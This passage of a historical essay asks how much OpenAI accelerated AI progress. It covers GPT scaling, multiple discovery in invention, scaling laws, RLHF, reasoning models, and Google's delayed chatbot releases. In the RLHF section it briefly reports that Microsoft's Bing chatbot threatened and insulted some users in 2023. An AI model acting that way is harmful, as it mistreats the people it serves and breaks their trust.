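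OpenAI supplied the better language model a few months later. *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), its announcement of GPT-1 on 11 June, described the approach as "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training". In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues named the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. Their main change was to replace the recurrent network, which they said could use only nearby words, with a transformer. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, and after fine-tuning it achieved the best results on 9 of 12 tests. Their stated aim was to need fewer labelled examples, which every company working on language wanted. These reasons had little to do with the dangers of AI, so the step could have appealed to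 researchers anywhere.

Four months later, Google published *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer trained to use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-1 used only the words that came before. BERT set records on eleven tasks and raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from GPT-1's 72.8 to 80.5. Google's researchers were therefore comparing their results with OpenAI's, so October 2018 is not a reliable estimate of when they would have built such a model without GPT-1. But they already had the transformer, ELMo and ULMFiT, and four months is a short time to conceive, train and write up such a model. Without GPT-1, the combination of transformers and pretraining seems more likely to have been delayed by months than by years.

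OpenAI has a stronger claim to the idea that pretraining might be enough by itself. ELMo, ULMFiT, BERT and GPT-1 all relied on labelled examples for their main results. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI presented GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT", trained on 8 million web pages, that could attempt tasks without them. Users got it to attempt a summary or translation by giving it suitable text to continue. It set records on several tests of predicting missing words but did badly at most other tasks, getting only 4 per cent right on one set of factual questions. OpenAI expected such results to improve with more computing power and data, and noted that others had published similar hypotheses.

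### A hundredfold in fifteen months

A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The table gives the approximate parameter count of each main model on either side. It leaves out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on any one word and so look larger than they are.

| Date | Outside developers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | | GPT-1, 0.1 billion |
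| October 2018 | BERT (Google), 0.3 billion | |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook), about the size of BERT | |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia), 8.3 billion | |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google), 11 billion | |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG (Microsoft), 17 billion | |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia), 530 billion | |

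GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft made roughly the first tenfold increase within a year of GPT-2's release, and OpenAI made the second three months after Microsoft's Turing-NLG. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cited the other companies' models as part of the case for building a bigger one, along with evidence that a model's prediction errors shrink smoothly as it grows.

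The outside models, in turn, drew partly on OpenAI's work. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model "similar to GPT-2" and a smaller one similar to BERT. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but this did little to stop others from imitating it using the published description. In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute introduced GROVER, which OpenAI listed as a GPT-2-style model. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, it acknowledged in its announcement, *GPT-2* (2019), that larger language models had come out since August.

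Language models might also have grown larger without GPT-2. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, credits BERT with setting off a "gold rush" towards larger models, and Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) cites BERT and GPT-2 together. If BERT was the main influence, outside developers would still have built larger models without OpenAI, though perhaps fewer that could generate text.

The second tenfold increase changed what a model could do without fine-tuning. On a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 without worked examples. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without them and 85 with a few in its prompt. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 matched or beat fine-tuned models that also could not look anything up. It was still weak at some tasks, such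 as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. If experts were surprised even after seeing the results, few companies are likely to have been confident enough to pay for the experiment beforehand. This is a reason to give OpenAI more credit for GPT-3's size than for its design, which it kept almost unchanged from GPT-2.

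### The same ingredients, put to narrower uses

By the end of 2019 anyone could download Google's transformer code, Facebook's RoBERTa, Nvidia's software for training large models and GPT-2. Most outside groups used them to do particular language tasks better. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated Google's work on BERT, found that Google had trained it for too little time, and improved its scores on the standard tests. Google's researchers came closer to a general method in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, by treating every task as turning one text into another, but they still fine-tuned the model. Microsoft fine-tuned Turing-NLG to write summaries and hoped to use it in Office and in its digital assistants.

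Microsoft's Turing-NLG and Google's Meena were exceptions. Microsoft argued that training one large central model for many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each, and showed Turing-NLG answering some questions from what it had learned in pretraining. Meena, from January 2020, was a chatbot meant to talk about anything. The outside developers' ideas were therefore closer to those behind GPT-3 than the difference in model size suggests.

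One explanation for their smaller models is that the software for training larger ones was new. A model with more than about 1.3 billion parameters did not fit on a single graphics processor, so training a larger one required software to divide it among many. Nvidia published such software in September 2019, and by February 2020 Microsoft had cut the number of processors needed for one kind of training run from 1,024 to 256. OpenAI trained GPT-3 soon afterwards on a cluster that Microsoft provided. If this explanation is right, OpenAI scaled up as soon as it could, and others were not far behind.

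But Microsoft and Nvidia wrote the software themselves and had the chips, and they did not go straight on to build a model of GPT-3's size. Smaller, fine-tuned models already served most of the products they had in mind. This suggests that they lacked a reason to spend the money, and OpenAI had one because it was aiming at AGI.

Microsoft and Nvidia built a model three times as large as GPT-3 because of what GPT-3 had shown was possible. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) pointed to GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, tested their own model in the same way and drew on OpenAI's method of preparing training text. Rewon Child is an author of both this paper and the GPT-3 paper. By 2022 Google had built PaLM, which was of similar size, and Chinese developers had also built models with more than 100 billion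 parameters. Because all these models came after GPT-3, they are good evidence that others could build such a model but much weaker evidence that they would have done so without GPT-3's example.

The growth of outside models gives a rough estimate of the delay without GPT-3. Microsoft's largest published language models grew about sixfold a year from Turing-NLG to Megatron-Turing NLG. At that rate, they would have passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in mid-2021, about a year after GPT-3. At the faster rate between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, about elevenfold in a year, they would have reached that size by early 2021, a delay of about eight months. Both estimates are probably too low, because OpenAI's models encouraged the growth they are based on. If outside developers had remained content with fine-tuning, the delay could have been much longer.

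## Inventions made by several groups at once

The estimate of eight months to a year for GPT-3 is based on a few models. People who think AGI was coming anyway can also cite the history of invention, a much longer record in which independent groups have often reached the same result at about the same time. If invention normally works this way, removing one group changes little, because another is close behind.

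### The argument from multiple discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, beating Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made at about the same time, in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and discoveries with only one discoverer singletons. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that multiples suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all come upon it.

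In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had gone further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton, or discovery made only once, would have been made again if the first publication hadn't stopped others from pursuing it. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, because people who expected no competition would have no reason to hurry. The proposal is hard to test because almost no historical record could count against it if multiples confirm it and singletons are treated as interrupted multiples.

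The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, applied the argument to famous technologies, from the steam engine to the computer. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, invented the integrated circuit at different companies within a few months of each other, and Noyce called it "an idea whose time had come". Lemley attributes this pattern to several causes, including new demand that attracts many inventors at once, cheaper components that make the same product feasible for all of them, and the published knowledge they share. He allows a few exceptions, most of which began with an accident, as penicillin did. Chester Carlson's photocopier did not, but Lemley found nobody else close to inventing it.

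All of Lemley's reasons apply to AI, where every developer could buy the same graphics processors and read the same papers. But he also thinks the fear of losing a race may make inventors work faster, in which case removing one competitor would slow the rest.

### Selected lists and loose definitions

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases of independent discovery. The economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that their list proves it is possible but cannot show how common it is. They went looking for such cases, and nobody counted the discoveries that had only one discoverer.

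It is also unclear when two inventions are the same. John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked four of Lemley's cases and argued on IPWatchdog (2011) that he was wrong about all four. On James Watt's steam engine, they objected that another engineer who experimented "along similar lines" had not necessarily made the same invention. They took an English court's decision to uphold Watt's patent against earlier ones as proof that his engine was different. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley pointed out that he had covered 33 inventions and said that his critics agreed with him about two of the four. They denied agreeing with him about either.

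In that reply, Lemley said his claim was that important inventions were often cases of "sequential improvement or simultaneous invention". If two people make the same thing separately, either can replace the other, but if one improves on what the other made, removing the earlier inventor may delay both the original and the improvement.

Historians also use the word "simultaneous" loosely. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. A gap of a few years hardly matters in a history of the steam engine, but the dispute about AI is over gaps of that size. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, which came out less than two years apart, OpenAI's largest model grew about 1,500-fold.

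### How common independent discovery is

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, explains multiples largely by chance. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k of them make the discovery, and μ is the average number of discoverers. In 1978 Simonton found that this formula predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per case on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance, the ripeness of the times and individual genius as explanations. Chance did best, followed by ripeness.

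The formula also gives the probability that nobody makes a discovery. Simonton put it at over a third, which means that μ is about 1. If μ is 1, the chance of no discoverer is 37 per cent, of one 37 per cent and of two or more 26 per cent, so 58 per cent of the discoveries that are made have only one discoverer. The lists that others had read as proof of inevitability are therefore consistent with most discoveries depending on a single discoverer. However, Simonton inferred the number of missing discoveries from lists of multiples, so his result depends on how those multiples were selected. He also thought that the lists might leave out many multiples, especially those with few discoverers.

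Counting duplicates in a whole field avoids this problem. Clancy describes Hill and Stein's study of structural biology, where teams deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before publication. Using this database, the researchers found that two teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar rate of about 2.5 per cent per project. The rate for American patents is far lower, at about 0.02 per cent. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications. However, these disputes exclude rivals who gave up before applying.

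Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. He assumed that if later authors keep citing two papers in the same brackets, they regard the papers as equivalent. A search of PubMed, a database of 29.3 million mostly biomedical papers, produced 10,927 pairs. The papers in a pair tended to use similar wording and to be published around the same time, often back to back in the same journal. The count is not a reliable measure of how often simultaneous discovery happens, because the method works only for papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full. Bikard also writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the method depends on scientists' willingness to share credit between teams, which is much less common for inventions.

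Important discoveries are more likely than ordinary ones to have other teams that would make them. In structural biology, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if a missed discovery has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being made each year, it will probably still be missing after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, which he suggests for important ideas, the probability that it will still be missing falls to 12 per cent.

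Even with a 10 per cent chance of a replacement each year, the average wait would be ten years if that chance stayed the same. For an average wait of two years, the yearly chance would have to be about one half. This is plausible for a problem that several rich companies are already working on, but much less so for an idea that few people take seriously. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. GPT-3's size may have been one of these, given how much its abilities surprised experts.

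### What a second group knows

A fast follower learns from the leader, so its finish date is poor evidence of when the invention would have arrived without the leader. A group that did not know of the leader's success provides better evidence. Histories of invention often count both kinds of group together. Lemley treats television as an invention with many inventors, but he also quotes an account of how Charles Jenkins and Ernst Alexanderson first showed that it was "a real possibility". After this demonstration, stations in New York, Boston and Chicago began broadcasting in the first months of 1928.

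Knowing that something works shortens the search for it, even if the inventor keeps the method secret. Suppose a team has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. If the team tests them in random order, it will need five and a half attempts on average, or more than sixteen months. If a competitor's announcement reveals which idea works, the team needs three months. The announcement also makes it easier to get money. A manager who won't spend $10 million on a 10 per cent chance of earning $50 million will spend it when the chance is 90 per cent.

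Wars give some idea of what happens when groups cannot see each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. According to research that Clancy describes, the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. Under a strong theory of inevitability, they would have continued in parallel. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet scientists had worked a lot on such questions.

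### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) grows. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed that error fell as a power of the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT and colleagues published a formula that predicted error from data size and model size together.

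Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI followed in January 2020 with laws for language models. When data and training time are not the limit, they found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and N_c is a constant. A model ten times as large has about 16 per cent less error. They also worked out how to divide a larger budget. With ten times the training compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only about 1.8 times as much text.

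The OpenAI team cited the Baidu study and called it perhaps the closest to their own. Baidu had found the basic regularity two years earlier, so the discovery clearly did not depend on the safety-motivated labs. But Baidu did not go on to build anything like GPT-3, which OpenAI built within months of its own study. This supports the view that others would have known what larger models could achieve, but not that they would have paid for them.

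In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when training compute grows tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher but on much more text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large. Howells and Katznelson's objection applies here, because the three companies' laws are successive improvements rather than one invention made three times. OpenAI may even have slowed other developers somewhat, because models such as GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG were far too large for the amount of text they learned from.

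### Diffusion image models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced the method in 2015. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford arrived at a similar procedure from a different starting point, and in June 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley connected the two approaches and produced high-quality images.

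OpenAI joined in later. In May 2021 two of its researchers showed that diffusion models could beat the leading kind of image generator. On 20 December 2021 OpenAI released a paper on GLIDE, a diffusion model that makes pictures from written descriptions. On the same day, researchers in Germany and at the company Runway released a paper on latent diffusion, a method that needs less computation, can also work from text, and later became the basis of Stable Diffusion. Neither group could have copied the other's finished work, but both had read OpenAI's May paper.

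Google announced its own image generator, Imagen, in May 2022, seven weeks after OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Ho had moved to Google by then, and his team had been publishing on diffusion for a year, so they probably did not start in response to DALL-E 2. Of the four AI cases, this one fits the theory of multiple discovery best. Universities supplied the main ideas, and several groups were turning them into products at the same time. Without OpenAI, good image generators would probably have arrived within months of when they did.

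### The dispute over RLHF

Academic researchers were training systems on people's preferences well before OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper on the method in 2017. Researchers outside the two companies also applied the method to language. In September 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly at a German university, published a system that learned from human ratings which summaries were good and then used reinforcement learning to write better ones. OpenAI first released language work of this kind about two weeks later, so Böhm's group could not have copied it, although the 2017 paper was already public.

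Turning a large language model into a general assistant was a bigger undertaking. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, trained with RLHF to follow instructions, in January 2022, and DeepMind and Anthropic published their own RLHF-trained models within a few months. These efforts were not fully independent, because DeepMind had helped develop the method and Anthropic's founders had worked on it at OpenAI. The close timing suggests that any one of the three labs was replaceable, but it isn't evidence that all three were.

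In early 2023 Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, debated with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, whether somebody else would have done the work. Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He argued that the method was not bound to be invented anyway, because no lab focused on more capable models had built its own version in the year and a half since GPT-3 (in fact two and a half years). He did not count Anthropic, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

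Christiano thought someone else would probably have used RLHF. He credited ChatGPT to the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. As evidence that the method was inevitable, Habryka wanted examples from organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

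Christiano also argued that RLHF had substitutes. Developers can also have people write good answers and train a model to imitate those answers, and he thought a chatbot trained this way would have had a very similar effect. He expected that if nobody had adopted RLHF, it would have been because a cruder method worked about as well. Habryka thought imitation was less flexible and worse at preventing embarrassing answers, which had ruined earlier chatbots.

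In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took this as a sign that the substitute was not good enough to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that Google's LaMDA and an earlier OpenAI model, both trained without RLHF, did not.

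Böhm's work supports Christiano's view that others would have found the method, since it is the kind of outside example that Habryka asked for. It provides little evidence about when a large company would have used RLHF in a product. Christiano rejected the idea that work is harmless if someone else would eventually have done it, because most research matters by making things happen sooner. He and Habryka both estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have caused a delay of weeks.

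### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The company reported that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It did not publish the method and hid most of the reasoning from users.

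Competitors caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5. Both companies published their methods, which were similar and simple. They mainly rewarded the model for correct final answers and didn't use the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need.

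On the same day, two companies announced R1 and Kimi k1.5, which were much the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas would surely have put them on their list. But both companies knew about o1 and compared their models with it, and DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning. So two capable teams could reach the same goal in about four months once OpenAI had shown that it was possible.

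There is better evidence of independent progress from before o1. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, keeping only those that led to correct answers. In February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, along with a model trained to solve mathematical problems. DeepSeek could have known something of OpenAI's progress by then, because Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning.

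DeepSeek's results also suggest that the last step took little time for anyone with a good enough pretrained model. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek already had the algorithm, and its pretrained model was ready by December 2024. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken longer to try such long chains of reasoning or to spend so much on the training. The delay would therefore probably have been longer than the four months it actually needed, but a delay of several years seems unlikely.

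## Google's language models and chatbots before ChatGPT

Google's record before ChatGPT is the closest thing to a direct test of how AI would have developed without OpenAI. Google had the researchers, chips and money to build almost any model it wanted, and it started on chatbots without a working example to follow, whereas DeepSeek built R1 knowing that OpenAI had already made a reasoning model work. The test is imperfect because Google's researchers could read about GPT-2 and GPT-3 while they worked, and Google owned DeepMind the whole time.

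### Meena

Google presented its chatbot Meena in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Many chatbots of the time relied on complicated frameworks of hand-written rules and stored replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether a single large neural network could do better. They gave Meena 2.6 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-2, and trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

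To test Meena, researchers had people chat with it and several other bots about whatever they liked. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second mark was needed because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time. The average of the two marks was 79 per cent for Meena and 86 per cent for people, and no other bot scored above 56. The test measured how natural the conversation was, so it gave little idea of whether Meena could do anything useful.

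Adiwardana and colleagues also found that the score depended closely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next fragment of text is as hard as picking from ten equally likely options. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the score, and the researchers thought that lowering perplexity further might bring a human-level score within reach. Larger models usually predict text better, so Google had its own reason to build bigger chatbots before GPT-3 appeared.

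### LaMDA and PaLM

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started the chatbot Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined him, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. At its annual conference in May 2021, Google played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

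The largest version of LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena and somewhat fewer than GPT-3. The researchers trained it on 1.56 trillion words of web pages and public dialogue. Paid workers then held thousands of conversations with it and rated its replies, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings. Before answering, LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded any that it predicted people would call unsafe, and chose the best of those left. Like RLHF, this method relied on human judgement, but it did not use reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained LaMDA to use a search tool, which ChatGPT could not do at launch.

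Judges found 92 per cent of LaMDA's replies sensible, and they found its replies more interesting than those of the paid workers, who had little incentive to be interesting. LaMDA remained well behind people on safety and factual accuracy. Known sources supported 73 per cent of its replies that made claims about the world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30 per cent of its replies contained facts that the judges could not trace to a known source. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe for eventually making a product, and wrote that it was "not the final version".

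Google's next large model, PaLM, appeared in April 2022. It was a general language model rather than a chatbot, with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and Google trained it on about 780 billion word fragments. The *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) reports that PaLM came close to human performance on four tasks when its prompt included a few worked examples. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 58 per cent with eight examples, while a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of such problems had scored 55 per cent. Google therefore had a more capable general model than GPT-3 seven months before ChatGPT, although OpenAI had also improved on GPT-3 by then.

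### What Google owed to GPT-3

Meena cannot have been a response to GPT-3, which came out later, and what its team learned about perplexity would have encouraged a larger successor anyway. But LaMDA, which Google demonstrated a year after GPT-3, had twelve times as many parameters as T5, the largest dense language model Google had published before GPT-3. Thoppilan and colleagues used GPT-3 as their first example of what larger models can do. They gave LaMDA its roles much as people gave GPT-3 tasks, by putting a few lines of text before the conversation. Google followed GPT-3 even more closely with PaLM, which it tested largely on tasks with a few examples in the prompt. Without GPT-3, Google would probably have kept enlarging its chatbots, but more slowly, and it might have taken much longer to treat one language model as a general-purpose tool.

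Google had the hardware to train a language model much larger than Meena before GPT-3 came out, so a shortage of chips does not explain why OpenAI built one first. Google trained Meena on 1,024 of its own AI chips (2,048 cores), going through the training text 164 times. It later trained LaMDA, which was 50 times larger, on the same number of chips of the same generation for about twice as long. The software for training such large models was still new when Google trained Meena.

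Using that hardware for one very large model would have required many researchers to give up their own experiments. Shazeer told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that everyone at Google Brain had one credit for chips, which they could pool with other people's. He liked the system because it encouraged people to drop ideas that were not working, whereas researchers who need a manager's approval have a reason to insist that everything is going well. But David Luan, an early OpenAI employee who later led Google's work on language models, blames the credit system for Google's trouble in building larger models, according to Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a summary of an interview with him.

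Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter still at Stanford in December 2025. In the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he says Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting. He says it did not take the transformer seriously enough when it published the design in 2017, did not necessarily invest in more computing power for it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", he adds, with the help of former Google researchers such as Sutskever.

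Brin's admission is good evidence about the years just after 2017, when he was still involved in running Google. It is weaker evidence about the decisions on Meena and LaMDA, because he stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and started going into the office again in 2023, as Lichtenberg reports in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2026).

### Why Google did not release its chatbots

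De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would transform how people searched the internet. Fox Business reports that they asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, to put a public demonstration of it online, and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives turned them down several times. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.

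One reason executives gave was Google's AI Principles, seven commitments that Pichai had announced in 2018, around the time employees were protesting against the company's work on a military drone project. After publishing the Meena paper, the team had proposed a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, says that Google's leaders rejected this because Meena did not meet the principles on safety and fairness. The objection had some merit. Thoppilan and colleagues based their safety test for LaMDA on the principles, and even after fine-tuning, the model scored well below the paid workers. But requiring a chatbot to be as safe as a careful person could delay its release for a long time.

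Public relations mattered too, according to Nemade, who told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that publicity was "always top of mind for leaders", and that they remembered Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Google had more to lose from such an episode than a start-up did, because search advertising brought in most of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google Search, and people might use Search less if the chatbot answered their questions well.

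Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, adds that the company misjudged what chatbots were for. He told Patel that many employees enjoyed talking to Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but Google assessed it as a search engine, which ideally gives the right answer every time, and by that standard Meena was poor. Dean says Google did not quite appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a letter to a vet or summarising a text. If he is right, a safer chatbot might still not have been released, because Google would also have had to discover that people wanted it.

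Google came closest to a release in 2022. It considered launching a version of LaMDA at its conference that May, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine says that Google changed its mind when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him and said his claims had no merit. His account of the cancelled launch should be treated with some caution because it gives his own actions a central role.

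Most of this testimony comes from people who already knew how successful ChatGPT had been, but Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, spoke four weeks before its launch. He told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people produce AI-generated material in bulk without controls, "not at this stage", as O'Brien reported in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (2023). It would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that", he said. Google was letting a few professional novelists try a writing assistant based on LaMDA at the time, but Ghahramani did not sound as if Google was about to open a chatbot to everyone.

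### Code red, Bard and Gemini

Google's managers declared a "code red" soon after ChatGPT came out, and Pichai moved several teams onto AI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The New York Times saw a presentation describing a "Green Lane" that would speed up employees' reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept, which Altman said on Twitter obviously meant "increase".

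Pichai announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, as Bove reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023). Google had based it partly on LaMDA. In a promotional video, Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, Fortune (2023) reported, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9 per cent. Elias reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (2023) that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched". One wrote that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed and said Google had been working on AI for a long time.

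Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The company told reporters that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement about chatbots, it had wanted testers to try Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Bard still made the kind of mistakes that had led Google to hold back LaMDA, so the main change was that Google would tolerate more of them.

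Google also merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. The two had been building large language models separately, but had already started work on a joint model, Gemini. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean recalls arguing in a half-page memo that it was silly to divide people and computing power between rival projects. Hassabis, who took charge of the merged group, told Fortune in February 2026 that even Google had not had enough computing power for two frontier projects, Lichtenberg reports. Shazeer says that managers have assigned most of the chips for Gemini, whereas Google Brain used a system of credits.

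Google may also have slowed other developers by sharing less of its research. Shazeer told Patel that Google now publishes somewhat less, and Dean said that it might keep the most important techniques to itself. OpenAI built GPT-1 on the transformer, which Google had described in full. If competition with OpenAI led Google to share less, other companies may have lost some of the time they gained from ChatGPT's example.

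### Whether Google would have released a chatbot anyway

Pichai said at a conference in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He said the chatbot still had many problems in November 2022 and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. By his account, OpenAI brought popular chatbots forward by less than a year, and Google held back only out of caution.

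Some evidence supports this. Google was demonstrating LaMDA-based search tools internally from early 2022, and it might have come close to a launch that May. LaMDA was much better than Meena, and Google says LaMDA kept getting safer and more accurate. Google also faced growing outside pressure, since De Freitas and Shazeer's new company released its own chatbots in 2022.

Google did release Bard a few months after November 2022, but to do so it had to declare an emergency, redirect teams, shorten its reviews and accept an imperfect product. Without the pressure from ChatGPT, it would surely have taken longer. Pichai also has a reason to make the gap look small, since he was in charge when Google fell behind.

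The opposite view is that Google had kept a working chatbot to itself for more than two years and would have gone on doing so. Nemade is convinced of this, although he worked on the chatbot only until 2020 and did not see the later decisions from inside. Ghahramani's interview supports him, as do Google's main reasons for waiting, which were not about to disappear. Its search business would have been just as profitable in 2024, and any chatbot it built would still have made mistakes. Hassabis calls this a "classic innovator's dilemma", in which a company is reluctant to sell something new that could undermine its main business. He says Google is better off disrupting itself because otherwise "someone else will", but that argument is far more persuasive once a competitor has appeared.

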